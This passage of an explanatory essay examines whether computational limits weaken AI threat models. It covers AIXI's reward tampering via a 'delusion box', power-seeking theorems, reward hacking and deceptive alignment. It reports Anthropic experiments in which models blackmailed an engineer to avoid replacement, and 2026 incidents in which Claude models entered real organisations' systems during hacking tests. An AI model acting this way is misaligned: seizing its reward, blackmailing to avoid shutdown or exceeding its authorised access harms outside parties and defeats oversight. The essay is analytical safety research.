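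A related paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), concludes that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". That is fair if the paper's agent is compared with one built for a single game, but it is severely restricted compared with AIXI. In Pacman, its models used at most the last 96 bits, which is less than four turns, so they could not represent even a simple rule that depended on anything earlier. The agent also needed occasional random moves to explore, because it could not plan far enough ahead to account for the full value of learning something.

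Its theoretical guarantee is also limited. Veness and colleagues argue, though not with complete rigour, that the agent approaches the best average reward in environments where the future depends only on recent turns and every situation remains reachable. No mistake is permanent in such an environment, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that can be destroyed.

### Seizing the reward signal

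According to the LessWrong entry *delusion box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users wanted. Hutter raised the problem himself in 2003. He expected that any sufficiently intelligent agent that people reward might manipulate or threaten them, and he considered this a general problem rather than one specific to AIXI. But he thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward signal directly, because this was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to how most people avoid hard drugs.

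In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau test this idea with an imaginary device called a *delusion box*. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and the agent can program it to change observations and rewards before they arrive. The maximum reward per turn is 1, and the agent can set the box to deliver that every time.

Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P. Suppose that by ordinary means the agent would earn an average of r if the box exists and, generously, the full 1 if it does not. Then not using the box is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), so using it is worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If ordinary work earns half the maximum, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If ordinary work earns 90%, it will do so by the time it is 91% sure.

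This comparison takes only a few operations. Ring and Orseau assume an agent like AIXI to guarantee that it finds the best strategy, and they also assume that it has already explored enough to be nearly sure about the box. Unlimited computing thus ensures that the agent discovers the opportunity to tamper, but it takes that opportunity because it maximises a signal that it can alter. A bounded agent that maximises such a signal has the same reason to tamper. If one of Pacman's moves also set the reward to its maximum, an agent that sampled 500 futures should find that move easily. Limited computing protects the signal only if tampering requires a plan that the agent can't find.

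Ring and Orseau also consider agents with other goals:

- An agent whose goal is to observe a particular result uses the box to fake the result, if that is quicker than achieving it.
- An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly feeds itself something predictable.
- An agent that wants to learn as much as possible avoids relying on the box, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world.

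All of these agents have the same computing power, so what they want explains the difference.

Hutter's comparison with drugs also looks weak here. Ring and Orseau point out that an agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can still reason and watch for threats. They then allow the environment to change the agent's code. In a simplified case where altered code always earns nothing, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code intact. They assume an infinitely fast external computer runs the code, but the argument depends only on the agent getting full reward while its code is unchanged and none afterwards.

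### The agent missing from its own model

AIXI's formula treats the agent's actions as inputs from outside the world. Each program computes what the world would send back after any sequence of actions, but none has to model what produces the actions. This leads to what critics call the anvil problem, in which a robot running something like AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer because nothing in its model connects that computer to its future choices.

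AIXI leaves itself out of the worlds it considers for two reasons. First, it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so none of those worlds contains an exact copy of it. This problem comes from unlimited computing, although a bounded agent has the same gap if it considers only programs that run faster than it does. Second, AIXI is defined as separate from its world. The Monte Carlo version shares this separation, because its models predict the world's response to each action but do not include the server it runs on.

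AIXI can represent its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall in the universal prior, 9% in the example with three programs, as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. Its reward after death is zero, so it avoids death if its ordinary rewards are positive and prefers death if they are all negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward could therefore make the agent suicidal.

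AIXI's estimated chance of survival also rises over time. In the example, one more symbol of any kind rules out the program that stops, and the 9% falls to zero. An agent in real danger could become more confident of surviving for the same reason. Leike and Hutter's original AIXI ignores death because it counts only futures that continue forever. It would choose a tiny reward followed by endless zeros over a large reward followed by the end of the world. This choice follows from the definition of value, so a bounded agent with the same definition would make it too.

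In Hutter's more practical version of the problem, a robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out, then stop for good. It has no experience from which it could learn to recharge, and more computing power would not provide any. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to keep it running while it learns, as animals have reflexes or a protected childhood.

Wyeth accepts that AIXI wrongly treats itself as separate from the world, but expects a small change to fix this. People survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body were separate, and he suggests that evolution dealt with the problem through warnings such as pain. He also argues that AIXI could learn that the world affects its hardware. If damage or interference sometimes made its motors depart from its chosen actions, it would notice and look for the cause. This seems plausible for minor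 damage that gives a warning, but it would not help if the first accident, such as a falling anvil, destroyed the hardware.

He also replies to several related criticisms:

- Paul Christiano argued that AIXI would discover that its computer already determines its actions, conclude that its choices have no effect, and behave erratically. Wyeth answers that AIXI receives its actions as given and needs no explanation for them. Even if it gave some weight to worlds where its choices made no difference, those worlds would not favour one action over another.
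- Nate Soares argued that AIXI could not negotiate with someone who can read its code, because it does not understand that its code is visible. Wyeth points out that AIXI has no code, since no program computes it. For approximations, he suggests letting the agent choose and observe some of its own computations, as people can direct their attention.
- To the charge that AIXI says nothing about how an AI might improve itself, he simply agrees.

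Wyeth first called his essay a set of rebuttals, then described that as a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly right but not yet precise enough. One reader replied that the biggest problem is the reward system, because an AI should care about the future only through what people want. That objection would also apply to an agent with very little computing power.

### AIXI as an upper bound

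*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AIXI at the top of a scale of intelligence. Its writers are mostly at Google DeepMind and include Hutter, Orseau and Wyeth. AI that matches a typical person is near the lower end of the scale. Superintelligence is further up, and the paper describes it as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

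The scale is based on the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. But Leike and Hutter showed that the score depends on the choice of universal machine, and that an AIXI built for one machine can get close to the lowest possible score on another. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may matter in practice and that AIXI's hypotheses do not include AIXI itself. They cite a 2025 extension of the theory that includes the agent and others like it.

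An upper bound doesn't show how close a physical machine can get to it. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close as we like to AIXI's score, but the agents in their proof do this by storing AIXI's choices for every possible history up to a certain number of turns. If each turn brings one byte of observations and rewards, the 10⁹⁰ bits of memory that Lloyd estimates for the universe would be enough for only 37 turns. Genewein and colleagues list the Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein limits separately, and say that these don't easily show whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

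They see a more practical route in today's AI. Training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as approximating universal prediction with limited resources, and developers could then add planning. They consider this argument incomplete, but the approach doesn't require a machine to try every program.

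## Rapid self-improvement and the distance to the limits

An AI that could do AI research might help build a better AI, which could do the research even better. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an *intelligence explosion*. *Rise of artificial general intelligence* recounts that he expected such machines to far surpass human intelligence. The threat is that AI would escape human control before anyone could respond.

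Physics by itself establishes that self-improvement has a ceiling, but not that the ceiling is near or that progress towards it must be slow. Anders Sandberg gives a short argument for the ceiling in a blog post, *Energy requirements of the singularity*. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light for a time t can reach a volume, and so a mass, proportional to t³. The Bekenstein bound on its memory is proportional to mass times radius, so its memory can grow no faster than t⁴. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of t, so the civilisation's memory cannot grow exponentially forever.

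This does not determine how fast AI would improve. If AI could improve by a factor of 10¹³ before reaching a limit, getting there would take 13 years if it improved tenfold each year, or 13 months if it improved tenfold each month.

### The argument from efficient brains

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the energy-efficiency limit for ordinary hardware is near. If the brain is already close to that limit, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve, and any large gain after that will need correspondingly more power. If the brain instead uses a million times more energy than a computer has to, hardware that matches it could still become a million times more efficient, and an intelligence explosion might achieve this quickly.

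Cannell begins with Landauer's minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) per bit at room temperature. He argues that a switch at this energy would be wrong half the time, and that a reliable one needs about 1 eV. He adds roughly the same amount for every nanometre a signal travels along a wire. If each of the brain's connections carries ten bits per second, the wiring needs about one watt.

Cannell treats each synapse, the junction between two neurons, as multiplying two numbers. An analog device needs about 100,000 charged particles to do this to eight bits of precision, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so on these figures it is within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

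He explains the brain's slowness the same way. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. A machine with the brain's structure and a chip's speed would draw 10 megawatts, and if it were the size of a brain, its surface would be hotter than the Sun's.

### How far the brain is from the limit

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the main steps of this calculation:

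- **Reliability.** A machine can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place when it erases the bit. It has to lose only Landauer's minimum, however reliable the bit is, which removes a factor of about 50.
- **Multiplication.** A digital device that multiplies two eight-bit numbers and discards them erases at most 16 bits, for about 0.32 eV. Cannell's analog method takes about 6,000 eV.
- **Wiring.** Moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive coasting through space carries its data any distance for nothing.

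Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in every bit and wire, and he agreed that he should say so. His claim is therefore an engineering forecast, which may be good for the next generation of chips but is less certain than a law of thermodynamics.

Cannell also points out that hardly anyone works on reversible computers. Michael Frank, a researcher in the field, estimated in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that it had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. The field's slow progress is therefore only weak evidence that reversible computing cannot work.

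A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as the brain's computation. At body temperature, Landauer's limit allows 20 watts to power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, or about eight million per synapse. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) compares a similar erasure rate with a standard model of the electric currents in a nerve cell, which needs 1.2 million floating-point operations per second. (The paper's erasure rate is more than twice as high because it uses too low a value for the minimum energy per erasure.) If each synapse performs that many operations and each operation erases several bits, the brain is almost at the limit.

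But a simpler model of a neuron needs only 13 operations where the detailed one needs 1,200. One study estimated that about one bit of information is lost when a neuron fires. If only that loss matters, the brain erases only about 10¹¹ bits per second, which would put it about 11 orders of magnitude from the limit.

Other estimates fall between these extremes. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, says the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thinks it very unlikely that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert thinks the same of neurons, because they use very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

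Even if Cannell were right about the brain, AI would not have to stay near human level. A skull limits a brain to about 10 watts, but a data centre does not have that limit. One gigawatt would run a hundred million machines as efficient as a brain. Cannell's argument would still apply to the speed of growth, because an AI with no room to improve its chips or software would need ten times as much hardware and power to become ten times larger.

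### A proposed energy limit on superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a stronger conclusion. They argue that a superintelligence running on present-day chips would need far more power than any country can generate. The preprint had a bolder title, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their estimate is

E = E_brain × f × G × s.

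E_brain is the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people the AI has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan take from the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of mouse neurons. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and ran about 30,000 times slower than real time. They scale this up to a human brain, correct for the slow speed, and get 2.7 × 10¹³, though their inputs give about 7 × 10¹². With their figure, an AI would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts to surpass all eight billion people. Surpassing one person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United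 States.

Neither result is a physical limit, since even the larger one is only 2% of the Sun's output. With an f of 1, the formula gives 290 gigawatts as the power needed to surpass all of humanity, about a quarter of US generating capacity. Stiefel and Coggan also grant that leaving out precise biological detail might make a computer 1,000 times more efficient. That would cut their lower estimate to 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, less than the 1.2 × 10¹² watts the United States can generate, though they say it would not solve the problem.

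Cannell's figures imply a far smaller f. He thinks a 300-watt graphics chip can perform about as many operations as a 10-watt brain, which makes f about 30. But a brain-sized network would not fit in the chip's fast memory, and he estimates that fetching every connection 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. That raises f to 30,000, and surpassing one person by a factor of three would take about one megawatt.

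Stiefel and Coggan defend their high value by assuming that human-level intelligence requires computation as complex as a brain's, with no shortcuts through clever programming. Sandberg had already answered a similar argument in 2016, made by Lawrence Krauss, co-author of the estimate of the universe's future computation. Krauss had calculated that a computer matching the human mind would draw 10 terawatts, and concluded that computers would take about 120 years to become as efficient as the brain.

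Sandberg replied that the energy a task needs depends on how a machine does it. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, which uses 72,000 joules at 20 watts. A 100-watt processor that finishes in 100 microseconds uses a hundredth of a joule. Simulating every neuron of the person doing the sorting would take far more energy than either. The same reply works against Stiefel and Coggan, because their f measures the energy needed to imitate neurons, and they do not show that a superintelligence has to imitate neurons. Sandberg thinks nobody can say how much computation intelligence needs until people understand intelligence better, and he doesn't claim that AI must use little energy.

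### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, adds up the possible gains from software, chips and production. It uses *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold.

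| Source of gain | Reasoning | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A future model uses 10²⁹ floating-point operations in training, against 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning, which leaves 5. Better data and algorithms than the brain's add 4 to 12. | About 13, the middle of a range from 9 to 17 |
| Chips of the current kind | Energy efficiency improves about 200-fold | About 2 |
| All chip improvements up to Landauer's limit | From 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations per joule | About 6, including the 2 above |
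| More chips, powered from Earth | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold | About 5 |
| More chips, powered from space | Solar collectors gather a billion times more energy | About 9 more |

The paper's limit for chips assumes ten bit erasures per floating-point operation. An operation on eight-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases at least eight bits, and the paper adds a couple more for intermediate steps. At 300 K, ten erasures need at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The chips the paper describes as current use about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, over three million times as much.

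A single switch inside a chip is much closer to the limit. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives the energy per switching as about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, roughly 3,500 times Landauer's minimum. One floating-point operation thus uses as much energy as 10,000 switchings, because it involves many switches and the chip also has to move data. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses Landauer's limit as a reference point far beyond current hardware. If chips never reach it, the cause will be engineering or economics. Reversible chips could use less energy per operation than Landauer's minimum.

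The software estimate is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues had to guess the size of a future training run and assumed that each of its operations would be as useful as one in a brain. Their range covers eight orders of magnitude, so the midpoint of 13 is only a rough guide.

### Where recent gains have come from

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train. In his view, better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan says only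 "most".

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is 100 times Forethought's figure for a human lifetime of learning. If a model trained on that scale is as capable as the future model that Davidson and colleagues imagined, the first part of their software estimate falls from five orders of magnitude to two. The whole range would then be 6 to 14 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10, and developers would already have made about three of the 13 orders of magnitude of progress.

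Hardware is still far from its limit. At 10¹³ operations per joule, the same run needs at least 2.8 gigawatt-hours, but at the limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ it would need less than one kilowatt-hour.

An intelligence explosion also requires AI to make some of these improvements itself. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests one of the skills involved, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. To separate research judgement from programming skill, the model being tested decides what to try, and a separate coding agent runs the experiments, using the same agent for every model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, or 120 hours of real time.

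Sherburn measures how much computing a model needs for its experiments to match the best human attempt at each problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, and was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the 24 recruited experts. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt. An AI that needs half as much computing for its experiments can run twice as many with the same chips and power.

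This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the 95% confidence interval for the 2.3-fold advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and the faster trend is less than a year old. When Sherburn uses the models' final scores instead, the acceleration disappears and the doubling time is 14.6 months. The benchmark also supplies the problem, so it doesn't measure skill at choosing a good one.

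More direct evidence is hard to interpret. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the conclusions.

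### Speed

The physical limits affect the speed of self-improvement mainly through hardware. With a given chip design, more computing power requires more chips and more electricity, and people or robots have to build the factories and power stations. In the debate over his essay, Cannell noted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did not yet produce a million high-end chips a year, and that even a tenfold increase would take time.

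Improving chip designs involves a different delay. Takahashi points out that new hardware may depend on physical processes that researchers have to test by experiment, and an experiment can't finish faster than the process it studies. Simulating unfamiliar physics in enough detail usually takes longer than the process itself.

Software can improve without new chips or power stations. Forethought estimates that software could contribute 13 orders of magnitude of improvement, more than the 11 from better chips and Earth-based production combined. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing each bit, but not how many bits a program must erase to solve a problem, so it cannot rule out a fast intelligence explosion driven by software.

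That does not make such an explosion likely. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the experiments needed to find it still take computing time. Cannell also believes the brain's software is efficient, which would leave less to gain, but he calls this argument softer and less quantitative than the one about energy.

### Final level

Forethought's totals are about 19 orders of magnitude from software and chips, 24 with more chips powered from Earth, and 33 with the Sun's full output. Nobody knows how much capability these figures represent. The gain for exhaustive search would be very small, because the 20 orders of magnitude from hardware would lengthen the longest searchable string by only 66 bits. No formula converts computation into results for research or persuasion, where a good rule of thumb can replace a search.

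Even without further software improvements or reversible computing, chips near Landauer's limit running on Earth-based power would allow about 10¹¹ times as much computation as AI used in early 2025. Building all this might take decades, but the delay would not reduce how much computation is eventually possible.

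## Power-seeking and deception in bounded agents

A robot needs almost no computation to infer that it cannot fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, and some of the best-known threat models rely on inferences that are not much harder. Limits on computation might still weaken these threat models if another of their premises turns out to hold only for an ideal agent.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

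*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as its main proponents. The usual examples are staying in operation, gathering resources, and preventing changes to one's goals. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to resist a change that would make it want fewer, because it would then make fewer. If the idea is right, people can predict some of what an AI will do without knowing its final goal.

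Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. The second claim is harder to establish. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The claim that agents will cause a catastrophe is much stronger still, because they would have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control.

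### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of power-seeking. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that move the agent between them. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns at least as much reward as any other. A state's power is roughly the reward an optimal agent could go on to earn from it, averaged over many possible reward functions.

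In one example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits and cannot come back through any of them. One exit leads to shutdown, a single state that lasts forever. The left exit leads to a room with two states. The agent can stay in the lower state indefinitely but must leave the upper one each time it enters. The right exit leads to a similar room where the agent can stay in either state.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average. Shutdown is then worth 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, the agent settles in the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, it also averages 2/3 if the lower state is better. If the upper state is better, the best it can do is alternate between the two, which averages 1/2. The two cases are equally likely, so the left-hand room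 is worth 7/12 on average.

| Exit | Power | Share of random goals for which it is the best exit |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 24% |
| Left | 7/12 | 29% |
| Right | 2/3 | 47% |

The theorem does not depend on these random numbers. For any set of rewards, we can count how many ways of reshuffling them among the states favour each room. Whenever left is strictly better than right, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes right strictly better, because the agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left. Each reshuffle that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reshuffles favour right as favour left. The same argument works wherever one part of a world contains a copy of another. Shutdown is only one state, so optimal agents that care about the long run tend to avoid it when they could settle in several others.

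Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Power in their sense need not come at anyone's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza without taking power from the others.

Of the theorem's premises, only optimality requires a lot of computation. Standard exact methods calculate a value for every state, which could take more computation than the universe can perform, even in a world whose state takes just 400 bits to describe. If only optimal agents tended to seek power, the theorem would have little relevance to any machine that people could build.

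### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes that premise. A decision-making procedure is *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as the utility it assigns to each outcome, can shift its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes. He can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An optimal player dies in the two cases where death scores 10 and survives in the other four. Other kinds of player show a similar tendency:

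- A player that always picks the worst outcome also survives in four cases out of six.
- A player that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two cases and has an even chance in the other four. Death is never the likelier result.
- A player that ignores utility and picks at random survives two-thirds of the time.

The proof still pairs each setting that favours death with one that favours survival. In the original theorem, swapping the rewards changes the agent's choice because the agent always takes the best option. Turner and Tadepalli require only that some swap changes the choice, for any reason. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller set, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set.

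The result also covers an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them. This agent might evaluate only ten options per decision, so the tendency persists under very tight limits on computing.

An agent still needs some competence to seek power. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early learning algorithm, never got out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could have sent it anywhere else. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can bring back a sword as well as the key from the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. If they are right, limited competence will provide less protection against power-seeking as AI improves.

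Whether an agent tends to seek power also depends on what its settings control. The tendency appears when they control final outcomes, which is also what makes an agent useful. If they control only the agent's next move, and only one of the five possible first moves in the game keeps the player alive, the agent will tend to choose one of the other four and die.

### Goals that developers choose

Both theorems count every permutation of a goal equally, but developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that even a careful designer may find it hard to specify a goal without bad incentives, which may be true, but neither theorem establishes it.

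Thorstad shows that the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on how many states each option leads to. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and the same doubt applies to shutdown. This seems a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts, although the mathematics still holds.

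Tarsney's results are more mixed. He proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer more power under several definitions of power, but also that no such definition can rank every pair of situations. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 25%, with the rest sharing what remains. Which option gives more power depends on the agent's goals. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because the first would give that outcome only an 11% chance.

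The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer that to a much weaker position. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative where many powerful agents compete and seeking power is risky.

Another difficulty is that developers use reward to adjust a network during training, but the trained network may not pursue that reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would produce different internal goals, which would make the training process retargetable.

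Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand instructions too well to make the crude mistakes in older examples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer to a direct question is only weak evidence of how a model will act during a long task.

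### Reward hacking and deceptive alignment

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the designers wanted. Thorstad cites an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and lost reward for every dry plant it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Training can reinforce such a trick once the agent stumbles on it, so the trick may take less computation than the intended solution. AIXI would seize its reward signal for a similar reason, but an agent doesn't need AIXI's computing power to learn the bucket trick.

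*Deceptive alignment* is a more demanding hypothesis, in which a model acquires a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well because it expects them to retrain it if they find out. Once it no longer expects correction, it acts on the goal. The model hides its goal during training for the same reason that the paperclip agent protects its goals.

The hypothesis has several premises that require different amounts of computation, none of them close to a physical limit. The model must know that developers test and retrain it, which is ordinary knowledge for a language model. It must infer that behaving well now will protect its goal, which takes little reasoning. It must also judge when it is safe to stop behaving well, which takes some computation on every task and which it can get wrong.

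The more doubtful premise is that training produces a lasting, unintended goal. In one small example of an unintended goal, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that the range of such errors narrows as systems become more capable and train in more varied settings. The example also involves no deception, since the agent collected the keys openly.

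### The blackmail experiments

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether language models would harm people to avoid being replaced. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes an early version of this test from the Claude 4 safety report. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

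Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, the model handled email for a fictional company, and an executive with a similar secret planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. No model attempted blackmail in a control version where nobody threatened the model and its goal did not conflict with the company's.

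The control suggests that the threat or the conflict provided the motive. The behavior took no elaborate planning, since the emails contained both the secret and the deadline. But this setup is also the experiment's main weakness. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the scenarios as stress tests that put models under pressure, and Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary work.

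The models might also have been playing along with an obvious piece of fiction. To check this, Anthropic compared how often Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail when it wrote that the situation was real (55% of runs) and when it wrote that it was a test (7%). The result counts against the simplest version of this explanation, although a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acted.

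### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic later found that Claude models had entered real systems belonging to three organisations during tests. It disclosed these incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it published a detailed assessment and added a fourth incident.

In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the test. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

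| Model | What it did | How it described the outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, then broke into a neighbouring system | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
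| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered user records at a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by accident, failed to quit, then entered another organisation's machine | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

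The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

Researchers also returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added clearer signs that the target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead in about 45% either way, so what it wrote about the target had little influence on what it did. A direct statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from using that route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

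Opus 4.7's main failure was assuming that it had permission. It took some action against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and more proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

These results weaken Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be an attack and not okay. It then decided the repository was probably simulated and continued.

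The incidents provide little support for deceptive alignment. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 did show some instrumental reasoning when it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account, which it needed to publish the package. But it sought these resources for one exercise, which falls far short of the catastrophic pursuit of power in Thorstad's third claim.

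The models also did not try to keep running for its own sake. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times. When researchers reran the internal model with an approved way to quit, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Giving up a task is not the same as accepting permanent shutdown, but an agent determined to preserve its future options would have had a reason to continue.

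The setting partly explains the behaviour. The tasks called for hacking, were unclear about what was real, and had sometimes become impossible. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may be much higher than in normal use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke such actions and the newer models took them only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

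Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions without a configuration error, in a separate test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic has a stake in how people interpret these events, and it has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently.

### Shortcuts and limited oversight

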